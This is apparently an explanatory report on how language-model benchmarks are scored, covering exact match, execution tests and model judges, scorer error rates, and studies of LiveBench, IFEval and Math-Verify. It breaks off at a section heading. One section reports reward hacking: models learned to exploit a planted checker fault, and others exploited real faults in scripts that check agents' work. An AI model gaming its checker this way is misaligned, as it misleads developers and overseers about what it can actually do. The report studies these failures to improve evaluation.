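# Scoring Language Models With and Without a Model Grader: Exact Match, Execution Tests and Model Judges

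## From a model's output to a score

A benchmark for language models consists of a set of tasks and a rule that turns each answer into a score. The published result is usually the average score, which depends on the rule as well as the model, though readers take it as a fact about the model alone. Language models produce free text, so a scorer has to decide whether each answer counts as right. The scorer may be a program, another language model or a person.

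Automatic scorers come in three kinds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in the checkers that assign rewards during model training, groups such scorers by what they compare an output with. Exact match extracts the final answer, normalises it (by removing stray spaces, for instance) and tests by rule whether it equals a stored answer. Execution-based scoring runs the output, or inspects the state it leaves behind, and checks the result with a program. A model judge is a language model that scores an output or compares two outputs, with or without a stored answer. Scoring is grader-free if no step uses a model judge.

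### A question, a program and a summary

Suppose a benchmark question says that a recipe needs three quarters of a cup of sugar and the cook has already added a quarter of a cup, then asks how many cups are missing. The benchmark stores "0.5" as the reference answer, or answer key. A model writes two lines of working and ends with "The answer is 0.5". Exact match works well here because a program can extract the last number, compare it with the key and mark the answer correct.

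If the model ends with "1/2" instead, the answer is still correct, but Gupta and Joshi note that a checker that compares character strings may not treat the two as equal. Scoring a correct output as wrong is a false reject. A looser program that searches for "0.5" anywhere in the output can make the opposite mistake, a false accept, when an answer mentions 0.5 in the working but concludes with 0.25. A model judge could also score this question, and would probably recognise one half in either notation. Execution-based scoring would work only if the model answered with a program.

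One coding problem in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, is to return the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list of whole numbers, counting positions from zero. Exact match doesn't work here because correct solutions can differ in their variable names or structure, with one written on a single line and another using a loop. A scorer can instead run the program on the three examples that come with the problem: the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, a list of five 3s should give 9, and the list 30, 13, 24, 321 should give 0. A program that mistakenly adds every element in an even position, odd or not, would pass the first two tests but return 54 on the third. A scorer with only the first two tests would therefore make a false accept. A model judge could also read the code and give a verdict without running it.

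There are fewer ways to score a summary of a news article. There is no code to run, and exact match would reject nearly every good summary, because two competent writers almost never produce the same sentences. A program can count the words that the output shares with human-written summaries, or a model judge can read the article and either mark the summary or pick the better of two. The terms false accept and false reject also need more care here, because they depend on a trusted verdict about what a good summary is, and that verdict normally has to come from people.

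Benchmark designers have mostly chosen tasks with an answer key. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring and 40.7% used it for all of it, while 17.1% used model judges for part of the scoring and 3.1% for all of it. The review ends in 2024, so the share using model judges may well be higher today.

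### How the methods came into use

Automatic scoring is older than large language models. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed *BLEU* as a quick substitute for human assessment of machine translation, which could take months. It counts how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with human reference translations, and it penalises translations that are too short. *ROUGE* (2004) applied word overlap to summaries. For reading comprehension, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD*, a set of more than 100,000 questions whose answers are segments of a Wikipedia passage. They chose this form partly because it is easier to score than free text. Their exact-match rule ignores punctuation and articles, but people still scored only 77.0% under it, mostly because their answers included or left out inessential phrases.

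Researchers also scored code by its resemblance to a reference solution before they began to run it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They also computed BLEU scores, which measure resemblance to a reference, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. Model judges came last. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces their wide adoption to two 2023 papers, MT-Bench and G-Eval, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade the answers of other models.

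### Scorer error, key error and invalid task

A misleading score can have quite different causes, and the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

A scorer can misapply a correct answer key. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, give an example from MMAD, a benchmark on industrial inspection with images. The model had to say whether a part was defective by choosing "Yes" or "No", and it replied, "The object is a nail." The benchmark's own scorer found neither option in the reply, so it chose the one with the most similar spelling. That was "Yes", which happened to be correct, so the model got the point without answering the question.

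In other cases the scorer works correctly but the answer key is wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) quote a word problem that begins with 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are. The key is 2, so any scorer that follows it marks the correct answer, 14, as wrong. Some questions contradict themselves, so no key could be correct. One in GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, mentions ten cattle stalls and then twenty. Vendrow and colleagues estimate that about 5% of GSM8K items are faulty. In most of the fifteen older benchmarks they examined, such faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

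Replacing the program with a model judge does not help if the judge receives the same incorrect answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for reviewing contracts in which a software bug had labelled some faulty agreements as compliant. The system correctly flagged an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the system wrong. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), such errors persist because benchmark labels stay frozen after release and later benchmarks copy them.

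A score can mislead even when the scorer and the answer key are both faultless, because the task may not measure the ability in question. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues separate a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, these are multi-step mathematical reasoning, school word problems and exact match. The metric does not reveal a gap between the phenomenon and the task. Their example is AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

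Whether a problem counts as scorer error or invalidity depends partly on what the evaluator means by "right". Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is to reward valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false accept. If only the final answer matters, the scorer has made no mistake, but it is still uncertain what the answer is evidence of.

### How errors change a score

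Let a be a model's true accuracy, the share of its outputs that are in fact right. Let r be the false-reject rate, the share of right outputs that the scorer rejects, and f the false-accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Points then come from two places. Right outputs contribute a(1 − r) and wrong ones contribute (1 − a)f, so the observed score s is, on average,

s = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

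Fiedler and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this relation for model judges, but it holds for any scorer that returns right or wrong. It also includes errors in the answer key. The rejected answer "14" counts towards r whether the fault lies in the program or in the key, which is one reason people confuse the two. The formula does not account for an invalid task, because in that case a itself is the wrong quantity.

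The same scorer can flatter one model and shortchange another. Lee and colleagues take a judge with f = 0.3 and r = 0.1. A model with a true accuracy of 0.50 scores 0.60 under it, while a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.84. The two kinds of error cancel at a = 0.75. Below that point wrong outputs are common enough for the false accepts to dominate, and above it the false rejects do. (An evaluator who has good estimates of r and f can solve the formula for a.)

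For comparing models, what matters is whether they share the same r and f. If they do, subtracting one score from the other gives

s_A − s_B = (1 − r − f)(a_A − a_B)

As long as r and f add up to less than 1, the better model still scores higher on average. The gap shrinks, from ten points to six with the judge just described, so chance can hide it more easily. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a grader from a different model family scored the same agents about 11.5 points higher but ranked them identically. Often the scores themselves hardly change either. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents with short, unambiguous answers, three other judges re-scored 3,384 stored responses against the reference answers, and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

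Scoring errors can reverse the ranking of two models if the error rates differ between them. Suppose a scorer never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0). Model A is right 80% of the time but often uses unusual notation, and the scorer rejects 10% of its right answers. Model B is right 75% of the time and writes plainly, and the scorer rejects only 2% of its right answers. Then A scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and B scores 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735, so the less accurate model ranks higher. If the scorer also rejected 10% of B's right answers, B would score 0.675. With A's false-reject rate at 10%, B outscores A whenever its own rate is below 4%.

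When Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, they conceded that it would sometimes penalize a fluent phrase merely because the references worded it differently. They argued that these errors would cancel out because the metric treats all systems alike. The 2005 round of a US government translation contest showed the limits of that argument. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) found that the entry human assessors ranked first came sixth under BLEU. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were fully automatic statistical systems of one type. BLEU explained most of the variation in human adequacy ratings among those six (R² = 0.87), but very little once the human-assisted entry was included (R² = 0.14).

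Model judges can produce reversals too. Fiedler had two of them grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 behind with the other. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when grading Gemma than when grading Qwen. The factor 1 − r − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

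A ranking can stay the same even when the scorer's error rate differs between models. Hasan and Lwowski took stored outputs from five models on MMAD and changed only what the scorer does when it cannot find an answer. Scores moved by 21 and 22 points for the two models that tended to ramble and did not change for the three that replied with just an option letter, but they found no robust change in the order of the models. On another benchmark, accepting a slightly different answer format moved one model from last place to fourth. Whether a ranking changes depends on how the difference in errors compares with the real gap between the models, and readers cannot determine either from a published score alone.

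### Same output, same verdict

Exact match and most execution tests are deterministic, meaning they return the same verdict every time they score the same output. Since the outputs were also fixed, Hasan and Lwowski could attribute every change in a score to the scorer. However, the released scorers for MMMU and ScienceQA, two benchmarks they audited, are not deterministic, because they choose an option at random when they cannot read the answer. Model judges can also contradict themselves. When *Benchmark Factory* ran one grader twice, the two runs had an agreement of 0.81 on Scott's pi, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

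A deterministic scorer always gives the same output the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. The MMAD scorer turns "The object is a nail" into "Yes" every time it runs, so averaging repeated runs won't remove the error.

An evaluation with a deterministic scorer can still give different results from run to run, because a language model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random. On the problem about odd elements in even positions, Chen and colleagues estimated that a single attempt by their 12-billion-parameter Codex model passed the tests with probability 0.17. A single run would therefore record a failure about five times in six and a success the rest of the time. They drew 200 attempts at each problem to get a stable estimate.

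## Why some evaluators avoid model graders

Evaluators who avoid model judges have several reasons, some stronger than others. Anyone can recompute a deterministic score. It costs little and doesn't change when a company updates or retires a judge model. An evaluator can trace each error to a rule, and the rule applies the same way regardless of who wrote the answer. A program with an answer key can also score models that are better than any available judge.

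### LiveBench

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) introduced *LiveBench*, a benchmark that uses no model judges. They also wanted to limit contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Their paper describes 1,000 questions across 18 tasks in mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Many questions come from recent competitions, news articles and datasets. Each update replaces about a sixth of them, and the new ones stay private for a month.

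Every question has an objectively correct answer, but the scoring rule varies by task. Code has to pass tests, and an algebra program checks whether two formulas are equivalent. In one language task, the model restores the shuffled sentences of a film synopsis to their original order. The score is 1 − d/n, where n is the number of sentences and d is the number of single-sentence edits needed to correct the model's order. A 20-sentence synopsis that needs five edits scores 0.75.

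To support their choice, White and colleagues tested a model judge on hard questions. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, to mark answers as correct or incorrect without seeing the answer key. The answers came from GPT-4 Turbo itself and from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The questions came from three school mathematics competitions (AMC 12, SMC and AIME) and from Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who has which hobby.

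| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo: score by key | Score by judge | Judge's error rate | Claude 3 Opus: score by key | Score by judge | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 | 54% | 64% | 38% | 56% | 43% | 39% |
| SMC | 71% | 59% | 35% | 59% | 53% | 29% |
| AIME | 14% | 36% | 21% | 7% | 17% | 10% |
| Zebra puzzles | 38% | 68% | 42% | 34% | 52% | 46% |

The judge did little better on the Zebra puzzles than a coin toss, which would be wrong 50% of the time. The figures imply that, on GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the 50 puzzles, the judge accepted 18 of 31 wrong answers and rejected 3 of 19 right ones (f = 0.58, r = 0.16). The AIME error rates look better only because both models nearly always failed. A judge that rejected every answer would have been wrong on 7% of Claude's, compared with 10% for GPT-4 Turbo. On AMC 12, Claude was two points ahead when graded with the answer key but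 21 points behind when graded by the judge.

White and colleagues call the study preliminary. It used one judge and one prompt, and the SMC percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 questions. They also note that the result wouldn't apply to a judge with the answer key, or to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. A judge from 2026 that can solve Zebra puzzles would presumably make far fewer of these errors. The study better supports the narrower claim that a judge without the key is unreliable on questions it can't answer itself.

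LiveBench has changed since then. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, still describes its scoring as free of model judges. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company Abacus.AI was running LiveBench 2.0 by November 2026. Five of its seven suites, including research and design, test agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Gemini 4 Neon led with 87.4%, weeks after Jumali (2026) reported in *15 Model AI Terbaik 2026 Versi LiveBench, Claude Memimpin* that Claude models held the top three places. Research and design tasks seldom have an answer key, and Faisal doesn't report how LiveBench 2.0 scores them, so the 2024 rules may no longer apply.

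### How well the arguments hold up

Recomputing a score requires the questions, the model's outputs and the scoring code. White and colleagues released all three for 40 models, and a UK government evaluation library has its own implementation of *LiveBench*. Outsiders can therefore discover that a score is wrong, but a reproducible score can still be wrong, as happened with the MMAD scorer. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from recomputing results, whatever the scorer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, now bases 60% of its Intelligence Index on private test sets or held-out answers.

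The stability argument is strongest against judges that a company hosts, because the company can alter or withdraw them. Evaluators can avoid much of that risk by storing a copy of an open-weight judge, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Scoring programs can change too. In LiveBench's first month, new models gave answers in forms that its programs missed, so White and colleagues amended the programs and re-scored every model. LiveBench's questions also change, and after two updates the average score had fallen by about 1.2%, although the ranking hardly moved.

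Deterministic scoring is cheap to run. In October 2024, putting all 1,000 LiveBench questions to a model cost between about $1 and $54, and the scoring programs would have added almost nothing. A judge would have had to read both the question and the answer, about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. The model under test read about 1,600, so a judge at the same price could have roughly doubled the bill. Labour may cost more than computing, since people have to write new questions and check the scoring, but judges need such work too. Zunic, in *benchmark behind the benchmark*, calls the judge "the hard part" of a benchmark, because it has to hold every task and every model to the same standard.

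When a grading program rejects a right answer, someone can find the faulty rule and fix it, whereas a model judge may give an explanation but has no line of code to edit. White and colleagues regularly read a sample of the answers that their programs marked wrong. As a result, they accept several ways of presenting a final answer, and on multiple-choice questions they accept either the letter or the answer itself. Evaluators can only fix the errors they notice, however, and White and colleagues look mainly for false rejects because they consider false accepts extremely unlikely. Yet their typo-correction task passes any output that contains the correct text, so a model could pass by giving two versions, only one of them right.

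Model judges may also favour their own answers, a bias that scoring programs don't have. White and colleagues found that two GPT-4 models did substantially better on Arena-Hard, which uses GPT-4 as judge, than on LiveBench. They attribute the difference to the judge's bias, although the two benchmarks also contain different questions. A scoring rule can still favour a model unintentionally, because a model trained to use the expected answer format will gain points that an equally able model loses. The people who choose the tasks may also have an interest in the results. Abacus.AI, for example, sponsored LiveBench and publishes models that appear on the benchmark's leaderboard. Rivals can check the scoring when outputs are public, but they can't tell from those outputs whether different tasks would have changed the ranking.

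The best argument for an answer key is that whoever writes it doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. To set a question on integration, a LiveBench script can pick a random function, differentiate it and ask for the integral of the result. The original function is the answer. A model judge without a key has to rely on its own ability. Gupta and Joshi cite one that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, so f, the share of wrong answers accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. However, people write many other keys and make mistakes in them, and as models improve, those mistakes will account for a larger share of the models' apparent failures.

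### IFEval

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, uses only instructions that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words, including a required keyword or answering entirely in lower case. *M-IFEval* (2025), a multilingual version, reports that the original has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction. Of these prompts, 305 contain one instruction, 179 contain two and 57 contain three.

*AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a model whose training used IFEval's checker, gives an example in which a user asks for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, in at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The checker receives the names of the two instructions and their settings, and it returns true or false for each. Neither check concerns stress, so three short bullet points about football would pass. An excellent answer of 105 words would fail.

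Even a word count depends on what the scorer counts as a word. The scorer in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) splits text at spaces and keeps headings and formatting marks, so a separate "#" before a heading counts as a word. That extra word matters when the target is exactly five. The study also tested six phrasings of the same requirement and found that phrasing affected success. A failure may therefore reflect how a model understood the request, as well as whether it can count.

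A program still scores properties like these better than a model does. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) extended IFEval to prompts with many instructions and compared rule-based scoring with a GPT-4o judge. The judge's accuracy figures were too high, particularly as the number of instructions grew, which hid part of the models' decline. But many instructions have no rule that can check them. FollowBench, another test of instruction following, also covers style, content and situation, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) notes that FollowBench relies on model judges.

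LiveBench adopted 16 of IFEval's 25 instruction types and dropped the rest, some because people rarely ask for such things. The models it tests have to summarise, simplify or paraphrase a newspaper article, or write a story based on it. LiveBench scores only whether they follow the added instructions, so a summary that misreports the article can receive full marks.

A short public list of instructions is also easy to train for. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* found that most models overfit the few instruction types in existing tests and did not generalise well to new ones. It introduced IFBench, a harder test with 58 types. Adding types makes memorising them less useful, but a program must still be able to check each new one.

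### The claim that rules cannot be gamed

Developers also use deterministic scorers in training, where a model produces many answers and training reinforces those that the scorer accepts. Some researchers claim that a model can't game these scorers. According to Gupta and Joshi, PRIME describes exact match as unhackable. They report that another survey, by Srivastava and Aggarwal, presents checkable rewards as effectively eliminating gaming, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

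Gupta and Joshi object that a checker is a program and can have faults. In one experiment they describe, researchers planted a fault in a checker for arithmetic tasks that made it reward wrong answers containing the word "python". A model trained with the correct checker got 85.6% of the tasks right, while one trained with the faulty checker got 0.6%. When a planted fault worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

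This experiment shows a drawback of determinism. A model can learn to exploit a mistake that a checker makes every time, whereas random mistakes mostly slow training down. Models have also exploited faults that nobody planted, including faults in scripts that check agents' work. Models can learn to exploit model judges' faults too, so this is not a reason to prefer model judges. The stronger claim fails because a compiler can correctly report that code compiles even when the code doesn't do what the user wanted.

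### Work that has no answer key

The main argument against scoring without a model grader is that much useful work has no answer key. White and colleagues concede this, giving the example of a travel guide to Hawaii. Business reports, advice and design also lack answer keys. Artificial Analysis now gives knowledge work a quarter of the weight in its index. The largest coding component measures whether a software project's maintainer would merge the model's change, and a maintainer may refuse code that passes every test.

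Limiting a benchmark to checkable tasks biases what it measures. If one model is better at checkable tasks and another is better at everything else, the benchmark will rank the first model higher, however many questions it contains and however accurate its scorer is. About four in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied on exact match alone, so this bias could affect the whole field.

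Designers sometimes keep the subject but change the task so that a program can score it. White and colleagues wanted to include olympiad proofs, but they didn't trust a model to grade them or to translate them into a language that a computer can check. So they removed formulas from existing proofs, shuffled the formulas and asked models to put them back. They argue that this should be far easier for a model that can write the proof. That seems right, but a model that can't write the proof might still place a formula by using the wording around the gap. A low score is therefore better evidence that a model can't write proofs than a high score is that it can.

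Splitting a large job into checkable pieces can also mislead. In *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), models built 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. Each product had 32 plans on average, so if each plan had an independent 2% chance of failing, only about half of the builds would pass them all. A user who needs the whole product would learn little from the 98% pass rate. The scoring also relied on a model, because an AI agent carried out the test plans in a browser.

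Defenders of deterministic scoring can reply that a broader test is no better if its scores are unreliable. This is a good reason not to use GPT-4 Turbo to grade Zebra puzzles. It is a weaker argument against model judges on tasks where they agree closely with competent people, and evaluators have to measure that agreement for each kind of task.

It isn't clear how much the selection of tasks distorts rankings in practice. LiveBench scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But the models ranged from very small to very large, which can produce a high correlation even when the two rankings order the best models differently. Faisal reports that Google led LiveBench 2.0 in November 2026, while Anthropic led the voting on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena is now called. White and colleagues suspect that some models do well in the voting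 because people like their style, so the votes don't settle which ranking is better.

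## Extracting a final answer and matching it to a key

Exact-match scorers extract an answer and normalise it before comparing it with the key, and many also parse it to determine its meaning. The rules for each step are written for certain forms of answer, so a correct answer in another form can fail at any step.

### One answer, step by step

The key to the recipe question was "0.5". Suppose a model's response ends with "The answer is 1/2." and the program receives the full stop as part of the text.

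The program first extracts the answer from the model's response. If the response ends with "The answer is 1/2.", a rule that takes everything after "The answer is" returns "1/2." with the full stop attached. A rule that takes the last whole number or decimal returns "2", so the program loses the correct answer before comparing anything with the key.

Normalisation then removes characters that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and the final full stop, which leaves "1/2". Some scorers compare this string directly with the key and reject it because the two differ. A scorer that doesn't remove the full stop would also reject "0.5." when the key is "0.5".

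Other scorers parse the text first, which turns "1/2" into one divided by two and "0.5" into a decimal number. They can then compare the values and accept any difference within a small tolerance, or subtract one expression from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero. Both methods match "1/2" with "0.5". But if the key is 1/3 and the model gives 0.333, only the tolerance check accepts the answer, because the difference is not exactly zero. If the answer contains an unknown, as in (x + 1)² against x² + 2x + 1, the scorer needs the algebraic check.

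Hugging Face's open-source library *Math-Verify* combines all of these methods. It searches a response with a list of patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the least. When a pattern matches in several places, the library starts with the last match and works backward until it finds one it can parse. It then compares the answer with the key as text, as a number and as a symbolic expression, with extra rules for sets, intervals and matrices.

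Math-Verify's result can change if the key and the answer are swapped. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the key is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the key is the interval, although the two mean the same. Hugging Face chose this rule, which rejects some correct answers, because a model asked to solve an inequality might otherwise get credit for copying it from the question.

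### Finding the answer in the text

The extraction rule alone can change a score by more than 35 percentage points. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 GSM8K questions and scored the same saved responses with three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. Taking the number after four hash signs, the format in which GSM8K stores its own answers, gave 87.87%. The third rule looked for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and used the last number only if it found none. It gave 54.59% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

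The last-number rule can pick the wrong number. It would extract 7 from a response that ends "so she earns 18 dollars, which she saves for 7 days". Verma had no human labels for the responses, so the experiment measures how much the rules disagree, not which score is most accurate. Gupta and Joshi report that extraction alone can shift scores by up to 10 points on MATH, a set of competition problems.

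An extraction rule can't find an answer if the response is cut off before the model gives one. In another of Verma's experiments, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of the responses and the model scored 51.55%. If published, that score would have looked like a sign of weak arithmetic, but a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off only 0.2% of the responses and the model scored 93.18%.

### Xin's audit of four scorers

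Evaluators normally measure a scorer's errors by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which take time to collect and are open to dispute. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used a method that needs no labels. Xin rewrote an answer key by a rule that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop, then gave the scorer the original as the key and the rewrite as the model's answer. The rewrite is still correct, so any rejection is a false reject. If a rewrite does change the meaning, for example by adding one to a number, any acceptance is a false accept.

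The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite and 4,990 answers. About 3,000 came from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math. Xin generated the other 2,000, mainly because sets and intervals are rare in those collections. This produced 307,420 verdicts from four scorers. Two were settings of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX (the typesetting code models usually use for mathematics) and one that looks for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was a program from DeepSeek's mathematics work that cleans up two strings and compares them. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison and finally algebra.

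Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the scorer claims to handle that form of answer.

| Scorer | Equivalent answers tested | Accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% |

The simplest program ranks first partly because the table leaves out 2,696 answers of kinds it isn't meant to handle, such as sets and unreduced fractions like 2/4. It rejected all of them, and counting them would lower its acceptance rate to about 87%, roughly the same as the cascade's. The result also depends on the generated answers. Without them, the four rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normaliser. The differences between scorers remain large either way.

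The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 equivalent pairs. The full set includes 8,313 pairs in forms that the plain setting isn't meant to read. Judging by the rejection rates Xin gives for each form, these 8,313 pairs account for a little under half of the disagreements. An evaluator could have avoided that share by choosing the right setting, and Hugging Face recommends using both kinds of extraction together on model outputs. Still, readers can't reproduce a paper's scores if all they know is that it used Math-Verify.

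Changes to whitespace or punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX setting's failures and 74.1% of the plain setting's. For example, both settings rejected `\frac{1}{2}.` as a match for `\frac{1}{2}` because of the full stop. About half of the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, which partly explains their large share of the failures. But the LaTeX setting also rejected them at a higher rate, failing 37.2% of them and almost none of the rewrites that changed how a fraction was written.

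Some of these failures may come from the way the audit passed answers to the library. Hugging Face warns that Math-Verify needs LaTeX inside delimiters such as dollar signs, and the rejected examples that Xin prints have none. Xin also acknowledges that models don't produce the 43 kinds of rewrite equally often. So the audit is better for finding faults than for estimating their effect on scores, and its acceptance rate of 79.9% doesn't mean that the scorer would reject a fifth of a model's correct answers.

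### Rejecting an answer and returning no verdict

The cascade failed to parse 12.7% of the equivalent answers, including all 634 sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions, and returned no verdict on them. It accepted all the other equivalent answers.

A benchmark will usually give a correct answer zero points whether the scoring program wrongly rejects it or fails to return a verdict. When the program compares two equal answers and finds them different, nothing in the results marks the mistake. But a missing verdict leaves a trace, such as an error message or a timeout, so the evaluator can send the answer to a person or another program.

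Counting crashes as rejections can also make a bad scorer look good, because a program that crashes on every wrong answer in a test will have a false-accept rate of zero. Xin therefore reports the share of inputs on which each scorer returned a verdict, and leaves the error rate blank if it returned none. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write scoring programs, also records passes, fails and cases with no valid decision separately.

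### A tolerance that grows with the number

The cascade's numerical step led to a serious fault in the opposite direction. It accepts an answer x for a key k if the difference is small relative to the key:

|x − k| ≤ 0.0001 × |k|

For a key of 100, the answer must be within 0.01, so the cascade rejects 101. For a key of 10,000, the answer can differ by 1, so the cascade accepts 10,001. For a key of one million, it accepts any answer within 100. When the answer is a count, any accepted number that differs from the key is wrong.

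Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with keys below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with keys of 10,000 or more. The other three scorers rejected all 1,287. The cascade's false-accept rate was 16.0%, but that rate depends entirely on how many of the keys are large, and it would be zero on a benchmark whose keys are all small whole numbers.

A fixed tolerance has the opposite weakness. A tolerance of 0.01 would correctly reject 10,001 when the key is 10,000, but it would accept 0 when the key is 0.005. A safer rule is to require whole numbers to match exactly and to set the tolerance for decimals by the precision the question asks for.

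### False rejects on real model outputs

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based scorers reject correct answers from models. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected responses from several models. GPT-4o, which saw the answer key, labelled each response as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the false-reject rates on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the models. The last column of the table is for a fifth dataset, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

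| Scorer | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly string matching) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The paper's headline figure, that rules reject 14% of correct answers, is the mathematics average for VERL, the simplest of the three scorers. The other two, which can interpret LaTeX, averaged 7% to 8%. Some of the remaining errors involved notation, such as failing to match a binomial coefficient with the same expression written out in full. Avoiding others required knowledge of the question, as when the key was π/4 and the model gave the same angle as 45°.

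At least 98% of the answers that each scorer accepted were correct, and in most cases the figure was above 99%. This percentage is the scorer's precision, whereas the false-accept rate f used in this report is the share of wrong answers that a scorer accepts. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a scorer accepts 880 of the correct answers and 9 of the 100 wrong ones. The scorer's precision is 99%, but f is 9%. When a model is very accurate, high precision is therefore weak evidence that a scorer rejects wrong answers.

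Huang and colleagues also found that Math-Verify rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. They attribute this to hard questions that only the stronger models solve, because the answers to those questions take forms that the rules don't cover. An evaluator who compares a new model with an old one would therefore underestimate the improvement.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure. The researchers collected four responses to each Big-Math problem and kept the 226,000 that Prime Verifier, a rule-based scorer, had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that about 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the key or the answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in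 one and an inequality in the other.

The 38% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of model responses. The false-reject rate r is the same 87,000 divided by all the correct responses, including those the scorer accepted. The dataset has about 250,000 problems, so there were up to a million responses. If nearly all were in the required format, the scorer accepted about 774,000, and r is roughly 10%. It would be higher if many responses were in the wrong format and dropped out of the count. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar rate from another study, in which a rule-based scorer rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a 500-question sample of MATH and accepted no wrong ones.

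The rate can be far higher when answers are longer or less regular. *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn olympiad-level skills from textbooks, uses rules first and sends everything they reject to a language model. In a check on answers from Qwen3-8B, the two stages together accepted 2,492 answers, of which the rules had accepted only 739. If the model's verdicts were right, the rules alone had a false-reject rate of 70%. (Using a model to compare an answer with the key has error rates of its own, which a later section covers.)

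Benchmark designers can lower these rates by choosing questions with simple answers. Xu and colleagues observe that developers often leave out problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. A low false-reject rate may therefore mean the questions were easy to score, even if the scorer would fail on many others.

### Re-scoring the Open LLM Leaderboard

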